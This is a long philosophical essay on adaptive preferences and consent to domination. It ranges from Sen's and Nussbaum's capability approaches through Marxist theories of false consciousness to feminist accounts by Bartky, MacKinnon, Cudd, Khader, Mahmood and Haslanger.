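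Many preference theorists would reply that only informed preferences should count. The economist John Harsanyi, for example, proposed counting the preferences a person would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was in a fit state to choose. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. Nussbaum answers that facts alone may not change a preference that comes from a lifetime of habit and fear. Before a woman can tell what she wants, she may need to be free from intimidation and to live among people who treat her as an equal. A theorist who adds those conditions, or who excludes sadism, relies on moral ideas that do not come from anyone's preferences. Nussbaum thinks he should admit this and state what people are entitled to.

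Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, which includes planning one's own life; affiliation with others; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. A just government must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each, and cannot make up for a shortfall in one by providing more of another. On this view, Vasanti lacked bodily integrity and Jayamma lacked the chance to work on equal terms, however they felt about it.

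Nussbaum still gives desire a role. She rejects what she calls Platonism, the view that people's desires have no bearing on what is good for them. The desires people have after informed reflection lend some support to her list of central capabilities, and she thinks political principles would not last if nobody came to want them.

Sen has never adopted the list. He will name particular capabilities for particular purposes, but he objects to theorists fixing one complete list before the public has discussed it. As Baujard and Gilardone (2016) read him, public reasoning gives each person more information on which to base her view, which can change while remaining her own. On this reading, a woman in Bihar who learned how much longer Keralans live could revise her opinion of her own health without simply deferring to an expert.

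But adaptation can distort public reasoning too. Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, points out that a group whose society has taught it to aim low may leave important capabilities off any list it draws up democratically. Nussbaum's list is safer in this respect, because a capability stays on it even if a group doesn't ask for it, but she seems to be putting her own values in place of the group's.

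### Whose values are on the list?

A theory is perfectionist if it relies on the idea that some ways of living are better than others, whether or not people agree. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, finds this idea in Nussbaum's account. According to Robeyns, Nussbaum calls a preference adaptive when injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what a person wants, so that she does not want something on the list. This risks circularity, because the list helps to identify the deformed preferences, and Nussbaum could then discount those preferences when people object to the list. Congress reasoned in much the same way when it refused to count the votes of plural wives.

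Nussbaum replies that she revised the list after discussions with people in several countries, and that they can accept it for different religious or philosophical reasons. She also argues that women who have learned to read or gained some independence do not want to go back. This is her best reply because it can be tested. If many women tried independence and then preferred their old lives, that would count against the list. However, Nussbaum chose the women she wrote about, and Vasanti, who became a campaigner, may be unusual.

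### Were the women making the best of bad options?

The philosopher Harriet Baber doubts that these women's preferences were deformed at all. She defends preferentism, a version of the preference-satisfaction view that counts informed preferences. She argues that the women's behaviour shows only that they preferred what they had to the alternatives they thought were available. Vasanti may have preferred a violent husband to destitution, and Jayamma a badly paid job to no job. That doesn't mean that Vasanti preferred violence to safety, or that Jayamma preferred low wages to fair ones. On Baber's account, the women in Andhra Pradesh would have chosen clean water if they had known how to get it. A preferentist can therefore agree that all these women were badly off.

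Nussbaum's description of Vasanti partly supports Baber, since a woman who thinks abuse is painful and bad has not persuaded herself that a life without it would be no better. Many people see such cases similarly. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that lay people often thought her attitudes were adaptive but also tended to see them as rational and free.

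Nussbaum could answer that Vasanti's understanding changed as well as her options. While Vasanti thought violence was a normal part of marriage, she saw no wrong to report to the police, and telling her where the station was would not have changed that. Baber's account also fits badly with Enoch's example of the woman who goes hungry, because that woman already has the facts.

Even if Baber is right about every case, and deprived women would prefer better lives, Sen can reply that those preferences concern options the women have never had. The preferences won't appear in what the women choose, and may not appear in what they tell an interviewer, so a government that relied on either would still overlook them. Baber's argument therefore doesn't defend the measures of satisfaction that officials use, though it may defend a theory of what is good for people.

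### Does it matter that the preferences are adaptive?

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples are problematic, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. The would-be composer who comes to prefer philosophy supports his case, since few people would want to discount her preference. A girl from a rich and liberal family might also read a book about self-sacrifice and decide to go hungry for her brothers' sake. Her preference is not adaptive, because she has every option open to her. But it is about as worrying as that of the woman who goes hungry because of custom, so the hunger seems to be what troubles us in both cases.

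Sen can accept this. He thinks an underfed woman is deprived because she is underfed, and adaptation only explains why she doesn't complain. Dorsey's argument is more of a problem for anyone who holds that a preference loses its authority simply because it came from adaptation. Nussbaum doesn't need to hold that, because her account also refers to her list of capabilities and to injustice. But then the list and the injustice, rather than the adaptation, seem to explain why the preference lacks authority. Serene Khader, another philosopher of adaptive preferences, defines them partly by their conflict with a person's basic flourishing.

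### Measuring a life and choosing for someone

Judging lives by something other than satisfied wants doesn't give officials a right to choose for anyone. Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which is her pursuit of whatever goals she has, including goals that aren't about herself. The wife in the bargaining example eats too little, but feeding her family may be one of the things she cares about most. An official who finds that she is malnourished knows that she needs more food within her reach, but this doesn't entitle him to make her eat it.

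Nussbaum similarly asks governments to secure capabilities and let adults decide whether to use them. The police should have protected Vasanti, and a loan or a place in a shelter might have let her leave sooner, but Nussbaum's argument would not have justified forcing her to leave the marriage. Nussbaum is stricter about children and thinks a state may require them to go to school.

Robeyns raises a difficulty for this division of labour. A woman may have a capability and not use it because she believes that it isn't really open to her or that she shouldn't choose it. If officials treat her refusal as a free choice, they may miss the effect of her upbringing. If they don't, they are judging her choices as well as her opportunities. They can partly avoid this problem by making the opportunity easier to see and use, for instance by holding literacy classes in her village at an hour when she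 isn't working. That gives her a better chance to accept, and they don't have to decide whether her earlier refusal was free.

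## What is false consciousness, and does the theory explain consent to domination?

The idea behind Sen's remark, that unequal societies make allies of the deprived, has a long history in Marxism. Marxists wanted to know why workers put up with capitalism when they far outnumbered their employers. Rosen's *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology* quotes the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, who said that the thing to explain was why most hungry people don't steal, rather than why some do. One answer is that workers have a false consciousness produced by their own position.

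False consciousness and adaptive preference overlap but are distinct. The would-be composer who comes to prefer philosophy has an adaptive preference, even though nobody dominates her.

### Three ways to be false

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished forms of consciousness that are false because of their content, their function or their origin. Suppose a coal miner believes that anyone who works hard can get rich. A critic could object to the belief's content by arguing that it is untrue or that the miner has no good evidence for it. The critic could object to its function if it keeps him out of the union and so helps the mine's owners, and to its origin if he believes it only because it consoles him and would give it up if he realised this.

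A belief can have one of these faults without the others. During a mining boom, the belief that hard work makes people rich might be true and still help the owners. Rosen imagines people with no scientific astronomy who think of the sun as their king and the earth as his people, and so conclude that the earth must circle the sun. They reach a true conclusion for reasons that have nothing to do with astronomy.

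All three faults differ from a simple factual error, such as misreading a train timetable, which a passenger will correct when he looks again. Many people in the same position usually share an error of content, such as mistaking a human arrangement for a law of nature. A belief with a faulty function may not be an error. A critic who objects to a belief's origin has to show how people came to hold it, which is unnecessary when correcting a simple factual error.

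*Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013), a post on the blog Understanding Society, quotes Geuss's summary of how the Frankfurt School, a group of German Marxist theorists, understood its own work. On his account, they criticised ideology for being "a form of delusion", not for being nasty or immoral. This standard is demanding, because showing that a belief is useful to rulers gives a political reason to wish that people would drop it, but does not show that they are deluded.

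### From Engels to Lukes

Marx and Engels wrote in the 1840s that "the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas". They reasoned that the class that owns the means of material production also controls the means of mental production. Their claim could be about what people believe, or only about which ideas circulate most widely.

The phrase "false consciousness" came later and referred to something else. *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a letter of July 1893, describes ideology as something a thinker produces "with a false consciousness", because he doesn't know his real motives. Engels was writing about theologians, lawyers and philosophers who think their ideas come from pure thought, when economic facts have shaped them, and who see history as a series of victories in argument. In Geuss's terms, he was criticising the origin of these thinkers' ideas. He did not apply the phrase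 to workers or to anyone's consent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), the French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy had used almost the same phrase early in the century. He coined the word "ideology" for a science of ideas that he hoped would cure false consciousness.

In *Class Consciousness*, the Hungarian philosopher Lukacs (1920) cited Engels's letter but applied the term "false consciousness" to whole classes. He defined class consciousness as the thoughts and feelings people in a given economic position would have if they could fully grasp that position, their interests and the structure of society. He "imputed" these thoughts and feelings to the class, and they are "neither the sum nor the average" of what its members actually think. *Reification of Consciousness* explains that workers have a false consciousness when they act from the motives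 of the bourgeoisie, the class that employs them.

Lukacs thought that people fall into this error because of their social position, not through carelessness. In an example he took from Marx, a worker makes enough in six hours to cover his day's wage but works for twelve. On Marx's theory he works the other six for nothing, although his wage seems to pay for the whole day. A slave, by contrast, seems to work entirely for nothing, although part of his work covers his keep. The way each man gets his living creates the illusion, so others in his position are likely to share it. Most economists now reject the theory of value behind this example, but the example still shows how an error could have a social cause.

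Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist, was less concerned with error. He wrote about hegemony, the leadership that a class exercises over others when they largely accept its direction. Roberts, in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, explains that Gramsci thought a ruling class could win resignation and even consent if it provided fairly steady material gains, or convincingly seemed to, and bought the support of groups between it and the workers. Workers who accept such a bargain may understand it well. Gramsci's account is therefore mainly about the function of the workers' outlook, which can help keep the rulers in place even where it is accurate.

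Herbert Marcuse, a member of the Frankfurt School, extended the criticism from beliefs to needs. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he called a need false if powerful interests had imposed it on people and it perpetuated toil, aggression, misery or injustice. He thought most people's needs to relax, have fun and buy what advertisements recommend were false, even if meeting them made people happy. Since a need can't be untrue in the way a belief can, he was objecting to its origin and its function.

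The sociologist Steven Lukes made a similar idea part of a theory of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Political scientists had studied who wins open disputes, and some had added that powerful people can keep a dispute off the agenda. Lukes added a third dimension of power, the ability to shape what people believe and want so that they have no grievance to raise. One of his examples was Gary, Indiana, a steel town where air pollution was barely a political issue for years. He assumed that the residents would rather not have been poisoned, so he thought their silence needed explaining. Like Marcuse, Lukes is concerned with the origin and function of people's beliefs and desires, but he also has to judge what their real interests are.

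### Did Marx think servitude was voluntary?

Roberts denies that Marx and Engels held the theory that later writers attributed to them. They wrote about ruling ideas while mocking German philosophers who thought that people would be free once they gave up their wrong ideas. If Marx and Engels had believed that wrong ideas were what held workers back, they would have been agreeing with those philosophers. Roberts takes the passage to be about printing presses, libraries and universities. The rulers control these, while the poor face censorship, illiteracy and exhausting work. On this reading, workers serve because they could not live otherwise.

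Rosen reads the passage in the more usual way, as a claim that the ruled absorb the rulers' ideas. The text could support either reading. Marx and Engels say that the ideas of people without the means of mental production are "subject to" the ruling class, but this might mean only that such people can't get their own ideas into print. *Marx and the Missing Theory of Ideology* finds three undeveloped and perhaps incompatible accounts in Marx's work. Marx seems to have left no theory of why workers consent.

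If Roberts is right, the worker's consent also has a different defect. A man who takes a bad job because he would otherwise starve is like the man in the drug trial, who sees his options clearly but has no good ones. Correcting his beliefs about capitalism would not give him a better job.

### How would the rulers' ideas spread?

Suppose many workers accept ideas that suit their employers. Elster asked how this could happen, since ideas that would suit the workers better are usually available. Kogelmann (2024), in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, calls this the origin puzzle.

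Some Marxists answer with a functional explanation, in which the ideology exists because it keeps the social order going. Rosen accepts that such explanations can work in biology. Giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves, and natural selection explains how the benefit produces the neck. The philosopher G. A. Cohen called this kind of account an "elaborating explanation", and Rosen argues that Marxists don't have one for ideology. He also sees no good evidence that societies generally produce the beliefs they need to survive.

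Rosen also warns against assuming that, if capitalism is oppressive, people who accept it must have a false consciousness, and that capitalism must have produced this false consciousness. People might accept an oppressive system because they are afraid or because they expect any alternative to be worse.

A defender only has to find a process that favours some ideas in a particular place, not a general law that societies get the ideas they need. If a newspaper owner promotes editors who praise low wages and sacks the rest, then the message's usefulness to him helps explain why his readers keep seeing it. Many Marxists answer this way, pointing to the rulers' control of churches, schools and the press.

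Kogelmann thinks this answer is incomplete. If many workers wanted to read attacks on their employers, a rich man could make money by printing them, and some rich men would put profit before class loyalty. Kogelmann also cites studies in which propaganda worked mainly on people who already leaned towards its message. Nazi radio increased anti-Semitism in parts of Germany that had a history of it. Elsewhere, a one-standard-deviation increase in radio access was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations of Jews and 45 per cent fewer letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*. Similarly, in northeastern Ukraine in 2014, Russian television won votes for pro-Russian candidates in areas that already favoured them, but reduced their vote where they had previously received less than 30 per cent.

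However, these studies measure how broadcasts affected people who already had political leanings. They don't test the effects of sermons and lessons in childhood, and earlier generations must have taught some Germans the anti-Semitism that made them receptive to the broadcasts. Competition between newspapers offers little protection where rulers can forbid it. Mill argued that men had used the whole of education to teach girls to submit, and neither of Kogelmann's objections seems to defeat that argument.

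### Do the ruled believe it?

In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the British sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner doubted that the ruled had absorbed their rulers' ideas, and argued that these ideas had mainly united the rulers themselves. Medieval lords needed shared beliefs about marriage and inheritance to keep their estates together, but official doctrine influenced peasants much less. Modern workers go to work because they need the wages, whatever they think of capitalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that disadvantaged people tend to see less of the elite media, spend less time in education and trust experts less. If schools and newspapers spread the rulers' ideas, they should persuade the rich more than the poor.

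The political scientist James Scott argued that much apparent consent is pretence. In the late 1970s he lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village where poor villagers were respectful to rich farmers in public but mocked them in private, pilfered their grain and deliberately worked slowly. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he gathered similar evidence about slaves, serfs and low-caste Indians. He used the term "hidden transcript" for what they said out of their masters' hearing. Subordinate groups have often imagined a world with the ranks reversed, and they can also quote their rulers' promises back to them.

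Scott's evidence suggests that rulers may be easier to deceive than their subjects, because the people around them have good reason to flatter them. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, thought that slaveholders never learned to reason about their own conduct because nobody on a plantation could speak to them frankly.

People who hate their rulers may still not rebel because they can't coordinate. Rosen compares them to hostages who could overpower a lone gunman if they acted together. It would be a mistake to conclude from the hostages' inaction that they think the gunman has a right to hold them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this mistake in much of the literature, where writers infer false consciousness from the absence of revolt and then use it to explain that absence.

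Ideology may still be part of why the hostages can't coordinate. Each will be slower to move if he suspects the others respect the gunman. Kogelmann accepts the philosopher Allen Buchanan's argument that ideology and coordination problems work together, so that evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

Scott's evidence shows only that many people who seemed to consent did not, and some of the others may have been sincere. He distinguished a "thick" theory of false consciousness, on which people believe their subordination is just, from a "thin" one, on which they merely think it inevitable. He rejected the thick theory as a general account but allowed for exceptions. People may come to believe in the system if they can expect to hold the higher position one day, or if their rulers isolate and watch them so closely that they can't talk freely to one another. Both conditions can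 hold within a family. A young wife may have nobody to complain to, and may expect authority over her own daughters-in-law when she is older. So what Scott found in villages and on plantations may not be true of the woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat.

### Why might the oppressed want to believe it?

Partly because of psychologists' research on system justification, Kogelmann thinks some oppressed people hold beliefs that work against them. He thinks they hold these beliefs because the beliefs also benefit them. A woman who has given up her career to raise children may feel that her family has sacrificed her interests to its own. If she believes a woman's place is in the home, she can think she has lost nothing.

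Beliefs can also motivate people. Someone who lives in a country with little welfare has to work hard to stay out of poverty, and may find this easier if she thinks effort is rewarded. Kogelmann takes this idea from the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. This idea could explain why only 29 per cent of Americans think the poor are trapped in poverty, compared with 60 per cent of Europeans, although social mobility is not very different in the two places.

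People can't believe whatever they like, but they can avoid evidence. Those at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable genetic disorder, rarely take the test for it, and the untested tend to plan their lives as if they were not at risk. Kogelmann thinks oppressed people can do something similar when the evidence is easy to avoid. A woman who is legally barred from voting can hardly believe that the law treats her as an equal, but she may still persuade herself that the roles of men and women are natural, because it is unclear what would count as evidence against that belief.

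This is close to Elster's account of adaptation, in which any benefit to the rulers is a side effect. It avoids Rosen's objection by giving up the claim that the ideas exist because the social order needs them.

Kogelmann's argument about self-esteem has a gap. A worker can protect his pride by believing that his employer treats him fairly, but believing that he is a good man whose employer robs him could protect it at least as well. The argument about motivation is stronger, because a worker who believes his employer is a thief may find it harder to show the enthusiasm that would get him promoted.

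If Kogelmann is right, telling people the truth can harm them. He thinks an oppressed person would be best off seeing clearly in a society that didn't oppress her, worse off believing the ideology in one that did, and worst off seeing clearly in one that did. A critic who enlightens a small group will probably leave its members worse off, because the system will survive unless enough other people stop believing too. Kogelmann doesn't know when this risk is worth taking. But he leaves out improvements that people can win without toppling the system. The women Nussbaum described in Andhra Pradesh became less satisfied after discussing their lives, but they also began to demand clean water.

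False consciousness therefore seems to explain why a particular person sincerely approves of her position better than it explains why oppressive societies last. Fear and the difficulty of acting together can often keep such a society going even if few of its members believe in it.

### Who speaks for the workers?

In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), Lenin argued that workers who organised without socialist help were likely to settle for better pay and conditions. Quoting the German socialist Karl Kautsky, he said that socialist awareness had to come to their struggle "from without", because it required scientific knowledge that educated members of the middle class had been better placed to acquire. A vanguard party of committed revolutionaries would bring this awareness to the workers. Lenin also thought people had to choose between bourgeois and socialist ideology, so anyone who turned away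 from socialist ideology was strengthening bourgeois ideology.

Roberts defends much of this. People who work fifty or sixty hours a week have little time to study how else society might be run. Lenin wanted workers to become theorists themselves, and his practical proposal was a national newspaper. Russian workers also had good reasons not to fight, since they would risk their jobs, homes and lives for something distant and uncertain. An organiser who asks them to take that risk puts their interest in freedom above their other interests, but he still has to persuade them.

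Lukacs's idea of imputed consciousness makes persuasion less necessary. If class consciousness is what workers would think, nobody can discover it by asking them what they think. Lukacs called the Communist Party the "organised form" of the correct class consciousness, and accused his opponents of confusing that consciousness with workers' actual state of mind. A party that accepts this view can overrule the workers in the name of the working class, and no vote they cast will count as evidence that the party is wrong. Leon Trotsky took a similar position at the 1921 party congress, saying that the party was entitled to maintain its dictatorship even if it temporarily clashed with the passing moods of the workers.

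Most of the theory of false consciousness does not need a political party to speak for anyone. A critic can use ordinary evidence to show that a belief is false, that it helps employers, or that people hold it for reasons they would not accept. Imputing thoughts to people can also be harmless. Asking what workers would think if they understood their situation is much like asking, as Harsanyi did, what someone would prefer if she knew the facts. The answer is a hypothesis that the workers can reject.

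The vanguard's claim to authority also requires that there be one correct view of the workers' interests, that the party know what it is, and that this knowledge entitle the party to act for people who disagree. Roberts objects that Lukacs treats the right course for a socialist as obvious, as if people who wanted to free the workers never had to wonder how. Lukacs later described his writings of this period as showing "a messianic sectarianism", and admitted that it would be a miracle if the consciousness he had imputed to workers turned into revolutionary action. Even if the party knew the workers' interests, it would need a further argument for its right to overrule the workers.

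Roberts reports that Rosen, in his earlier book, thought the theory encouraged people to act on the workers' behalf instead of representing them. Roberts replies that even liberals have to distinguish what people believe about their interests from what they ought to believe. This defends the distinction well, but it doesn't settle who should apply it when the workers and the party disagree.

Marcuse held that people must ultimately decide for themselves which of their needs are true, but only once they are free to give their own answer. Until then, it seems that someone else must judge whether they are free. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed asking whether, after free and open discussion, people could still believe that their rulers were legitimate. If the discussion actually takes place, the decision remains theirs. But a theorist who predicts its outcome and acts on the prediction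 is imputing a consciousness to them, much as Lukacs did.

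## How do feminist philosophers explain consent to subordination?

Feminist philosophers took up the Marxists' puzzle about consent, but many belonged to the group whose consent they wanted to explain. The American philosopher Sandra Bartky, for example, asked why women work so hard at looking feminine when nobody physically forces them to.

### Shame, inequality and deformed desires

In *Femininity and Domination* (1990), Bartky drew on Michel Foucault's discussion of the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any cell without the prisoner knowing when. A prisoner who might be watched at any moment soon starts to police himself. Bartky thought women did something similar under the imagined gaze of a "panoptical male connoisseur". A woman who checks her make-up half a dozen times a day is obeying this imagined judge even if no man is looking at her.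 She may also sincerely defend his standards, because she has spent years learning the skills they reward and giving them up would threaten her sense of who she is.

Bartky also describes a course for schoolteachers in which the women apologised for their essays as they handed them in and spoke hesitantly in class. They would probably have denied that they were less able than men. Bartky thinks they felt ashamed without any clear belief that would justify it. If she is right, there may be no false belief to correct, so giving such a woman the facts, as Harsanyi's theory requires, might change very little.

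The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon was more concerned with the value of consent between unequals. In *Toward a Feminist Theory of the State* (1989), she argues that the law of rape treats a woman's consent as a free choice between equals, although men usually have more power and women have learned that refusing can be dangerous. A woman may therefore say yes because it is safer than saying no. MacKinnon also thinks that inequality shapes desire itself, so that some women come to find submission erotic. A woman who says yes out of fear, like the man in the drug trial, would choose differently if she had better options, but a woman who has come to want submission might not.

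Anita Superson's *Feminist Ethics* (2024) suggests that MacKinnon and other early radical feminists wrote as if all of women's desires were deformed, probably exaggerating to get readers' attention. If all of them were deformed, it would be hard to explain how any woman noticed the problem. Superson thinks only some desires are deformed, namely those a woman would not have had without unjust social constraints. Satisfying such a desire mainly benefits the unjust system and the dominant group, often at her expense, while she wrongly believes that she is the one who gains. A student who dates her professor may feel flattered and get better grades than she deserves, but she also reinforces the stereotype that women need a powerful man.

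The fact that a desire benefits men is weak evidence that it is deformed. As Rosen argued about ideology, something can be useful to the powerful without existing because it is useful to them. Another of Superson's examples is a girl who wants to be a doctor, keeps hearing that girls are bad at science, and comes to prefer nursing. We need to ask, as Enoch did about the would-be composer, whether she would still choose medicine if the way were open. If she would, she has only taken her second choice.

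Ann Cudd showed that women's choices can sustain oppression even when nobody's desires are deformed. In *Analyzing Oppression* (2006), she describes Larry and Lisa, an equally talented couple who want one parent to stay at home with their children. Employers pay women less, so Larry can earn 50 and Lisa 40, and they agree that Lisa will stay at home because this leaves the family with more money. Ten years later, Larry might earn 70, while Lisa, after years out of work, could earn only 30. If they separated, she would earn 40 less than Larry instead of 10 less, so she has less bargaining power in the marriage. Employers also notice that women like Lisa leave, so they continue to pay and promote women less, and the next couple faces the same choice. The figures are invented, but they show why an outsider who tried to correct Lisa's preferences would be addressing the wrong problem.

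### The woman who goes hungry

The consent of the hungry woman in Enoch's example is harder to explain, because nobody threatens or misleads her. She goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and she approves of this. Real households can resemble hers. ALIGN's *Nutritional status and gender norms* reports that in some South Asian communities the male head of the household eats first and the women eat last, and often least. This bias gets worse when food is scarce.

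When a woman keeps giving men food after they have had enough, Nussbaum or Superson might suspect that she does so because her values are distorted and she has learned to think her own body matters less than a man's. If she were only worried about the men's health, she could stop once they had enough and eat the rest herself.

The sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti offers a different kind of explanation in *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988). She describes a type of household, common in North Africa, the Middle East and much of Asia, in which a bride joins her husband's family with almost no standing. She gains some by having sons, and in old age she depends on their loyalty and has authority over their wives. A woman who has put up with the hard years has good reason to want the system to last until she benefits from it. On this reading, the hungry woman gives the men extra food they don't need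 to show that she puts them first, and they may protect her in return.

Uma Narayan complains that feminists too often portray women in poor countries as "dupes of patriarchy". She writes about the Pirzada women, Muslims in Delhi who veil themselves. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, explains that these women depend partly on income from a shrine, and that the shrine's appeal depends on their visible purity. A woman who stopped veiling could therefore damage her livelihood. Superson suggests that a Pirzada woman may have mixed motives, because she may want to be comfortable and not trip over her veil, but also want not to seem sexually available.

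The hungry woman might also be acting on her own commitments, such as a religious ideal of self-denial or a belief that loving a family means going without. The surplus food counts against the explanation from love, and less strongly against the one from religion. According to Khader, feminists disagree sharply about a wife who reflects on submission and endorses it. Philosophers such as Marilyn Friedman and John Christman think a traditional life can be autonomous, while others reject any theory of autonomy that implies this.

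Giving the woman an income and a house in her own name could help show why she eats so little. If she was bargaining for security, she should start to eat more. If she doesn't, her values might be distorted or she might be acting on a real commitment. How she feeds her daughters could then help us distinguish the two. A woman who has chosen self-denial for herself need not want it for them, whereas one who thinks females deserve less food probably will. Even this isn't conclusive, because a mother who is bargaining may train her daughter to eat little so that the girl will please her future in-laws.

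Some women remain subordinate after small loans have given them an income. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* argues that neither Nussbaum's theory nor Baber's adequately explains one form of this, and that a theory of recognition explains it better. If a woman's family and neighbours respect her mainly for her self-denial, money won't replace the respect she would lose if she stopped denying herself.

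### Khader's diagnosis

Serene Khader wanted to identify harmful preferences without treating the women who hold them as dupes. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it was formed in conditions that don't favour it, and we believe the person might change the preference after examining it and living in better conditions. Cudd, who reviewed the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, notes that Khader avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because this would make women seem like mere victims. Khader also drops Elster's idea that adaptation is irrational and unconscious.

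The hungry woman's preference probably meets this definition, but the would-be composer's doesn't, because a philosopher can flourish. The definition also excludes the preference of the girl from a rich and liberal family who goes hungry after reading about self-sacrifice, because she grew up with every advantage. Her hunger is just as dangerous as the woman's, so Khader's definition leaves out some preferences that ought to worry us.

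The last part of the definition is a prediction, and it could be wrong. If the woman had food, money and safety, thought it over and still went hungry, we would have some reason to withdraw the diagnosis. Khader admits that people who really don't want to flourish are difficult cases for her theory. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021) goes further and rejects the assumption that people naturally move towards flourishing unless something interferes. Simone de Beauvoir had suggested that dependence can tempt people because it spares them the strain of deciding how to live. So a preference might persist under better conditions without being a considered commitment.

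Khader also describes mistakes that outsiders tend to make. They may infer a settled preference from a choice that only reflects a lack of options, as they would if they concluded that Lisa disliked paid work. Khader calls this "psychologizing the structural". They may also miss a trade-off between different parts of flourishing. In her example, a woman risks catching HIV from her husband because refusing unprotected sex would anger him and could endanger her income and physical safety. Outsiders would be wrong to conclude that she doesn't care about her health. Finally, they may mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation.

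In a later handbook chapter, also called *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader warns again that self-interested responses to bad conditions, and different ideas of a good life, can look like adaptive preferences. But her own classification seems to include some of these responses. The thesis *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* objects to counting forced trade-offs as adaptive preferences, such as a mother's when she can't feed her daughter and sees that the girl's survival depends on marrying a financially stable man. Cudd similarly argues that if only the circumstances need to change, there is nothing wrong with the preference, and it would be clearer to speak of a choice made under bad conditions. This seems right, and it would reserve the term "adaptive preferences" for those of women who might turn down a better option even if they had one.

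Khader denies that women with adaptive preferences lack autonomy altogether. They usually fail to want what is good for them in only some parts of their lives, so a woman who thinks she deserves less food may still stand up for herself in other matters. Khader adds in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* that boys absorb social norms too. A boy who learns that men should earn a living has undergone much the same process as a girl who learns that women shouldn't, so if this process destroys autonomy, hardly anyone is autonomous.

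Khader also worries about officials who believe that oppressed women can't judge for themselves. She describes a teenager who leaves school and accepts the husband her parents have found because there are no decent jobs for girls who finish. An official who thinks the girl isn't autonomous has little reason to ask why she is leaving. He may spend his budget on raising her aspirations, when she already dreams of a career and needs a job.

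Cudd replies that Khader infers what autonomy is from what it would be harmful to say, when a diagnosis can be true even if it is insulting. Khader answers in her 2020 article that "autonomy" is a philosophers' term with particular uses, such as limiting paternalism, and that feminists can reasonably choose a definition that serves those uses well. This is a good reason for officials not to treat oppressed women as incompetent, but it doesn't show that the hungry woman's preference is her own, which depends on what makes any preference a person's own.

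### The mosque movement in Cairo

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied women who seem to have carefully chosen submission. In the mid-1990s she did fieldwork in Cairo with a movement of women who met in mosques to teach one another Islamic texts and how to live by them. They tried to become more modest, patient and fearful of God, within a tradition that gives men authority over women. In *Politics of Piety* (2005), Mahmood argues that feminists who would call this false consciousness and those who would look for hidden resistance in it both assume that every woman wants to be free of male authority. She thinks people also exercise agency when they work to live up to a norm, as a pianist does by submitting to years of painful practice.

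One of the women, Amal, was outspoken by nature but told Mahmood that she had made herself act shyly until she felt shy. This resembles Elster's character planning, because she changed herself on purpose, but she was fitting her wants to what she thought God required, not to the options she had. Another woman, Abir, trained as a religious teacher although her husband disapproved, arguing that her duty to God came before her duty to him. Her piety can hardly have been an adaptation to her husband's wishes, since he opposed it. However, as Mahmood recognises, Abir could defy him only by mastering a tradition that ranked her below him. The same argument would not have helped a wife who wanted to disobey for reasons of her own.

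Some Western feminists feared that if they recognised the agency of women like these, they would have to keep quiet about the women's oppression. Khader (2017), in *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and “Other” Women’s Power*, denies that this follows. A woman can show skill and judgment within a practice that keeps her subordinate, so Mahmood's work is good evidence against the view that the women are dupes, but it doesn't justify men's authority. Cudd's work suggests a further question about how these women's choices affect others. If many women in a neighbourhood adopt strict modesty, a woman who would rather not may find it harder to refuse. The women Mahmood studied had sought out the lessons, so her findings are weaker evidence about women who never had another model.

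### Consciousness raising

In the late 1960s, American feminists began to meet in small groups to compare their lives, a practice they called consciousness raising. Typically, each woman answered the same question, perhaps about housework or sex, from her own experience, and the group then looked for patterns. MacKinnon regarded this as the method of feminism.

In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, Haslanger (2021) discusses a group of Black women who began meeting in 1974 and became the Combahee River Collective. They discovered that others had considered all of them "ugly" because they were "smart", and coined the term "smart-ugly". Each could now see that what she might have taken for a personal failing was part of a pattern.

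Haslanger's more recent example comes from a high school in Maryland, where boys circulated a list that scored girls' looks to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention. Forty girls then protested, and the school held a two-and-a-half-hour meeting at which several girls described being harassed or abused. The boy responsible for the list said afterwards that where such talk is normal, making a list "doesn't seem like such a terrible thing to do".

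Haslanger says that a new outlook can be mistaken, however powerful it feels, since neo-Nazis and opponents of vaccination have also come to see the world differently. She therefore sets conditions that a group should meet before it makes a claim on anyone else. The process begins when someone refuses to accept a practice, perhaps only out of personal dislike. She asks others in her position whether the same thing happens to them, whether she is overreacting, and whether the cause is only one badly behaved man. They need somewhere to talk where members of the dominant group won't correct them, and they have to guard against bias and differences of power among themselves. They may need to invent new words, as the Collective did. They then form a hypothesis about the cause of the problem and test it against social science and other outside evidence, a test that neo-Nazi hypotheses fail.

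A group that meets these conditions has a pro tanto claim, a real reason for change that other reasons may outweigh. Other participants in the practice then have a reason to reconsider it. Haslanger distinguishes whether a complaint is justified from whether everyone in the oppressed group will accept it, and from what society should do about it. Some women may reject a justified complaint because they value the practice.

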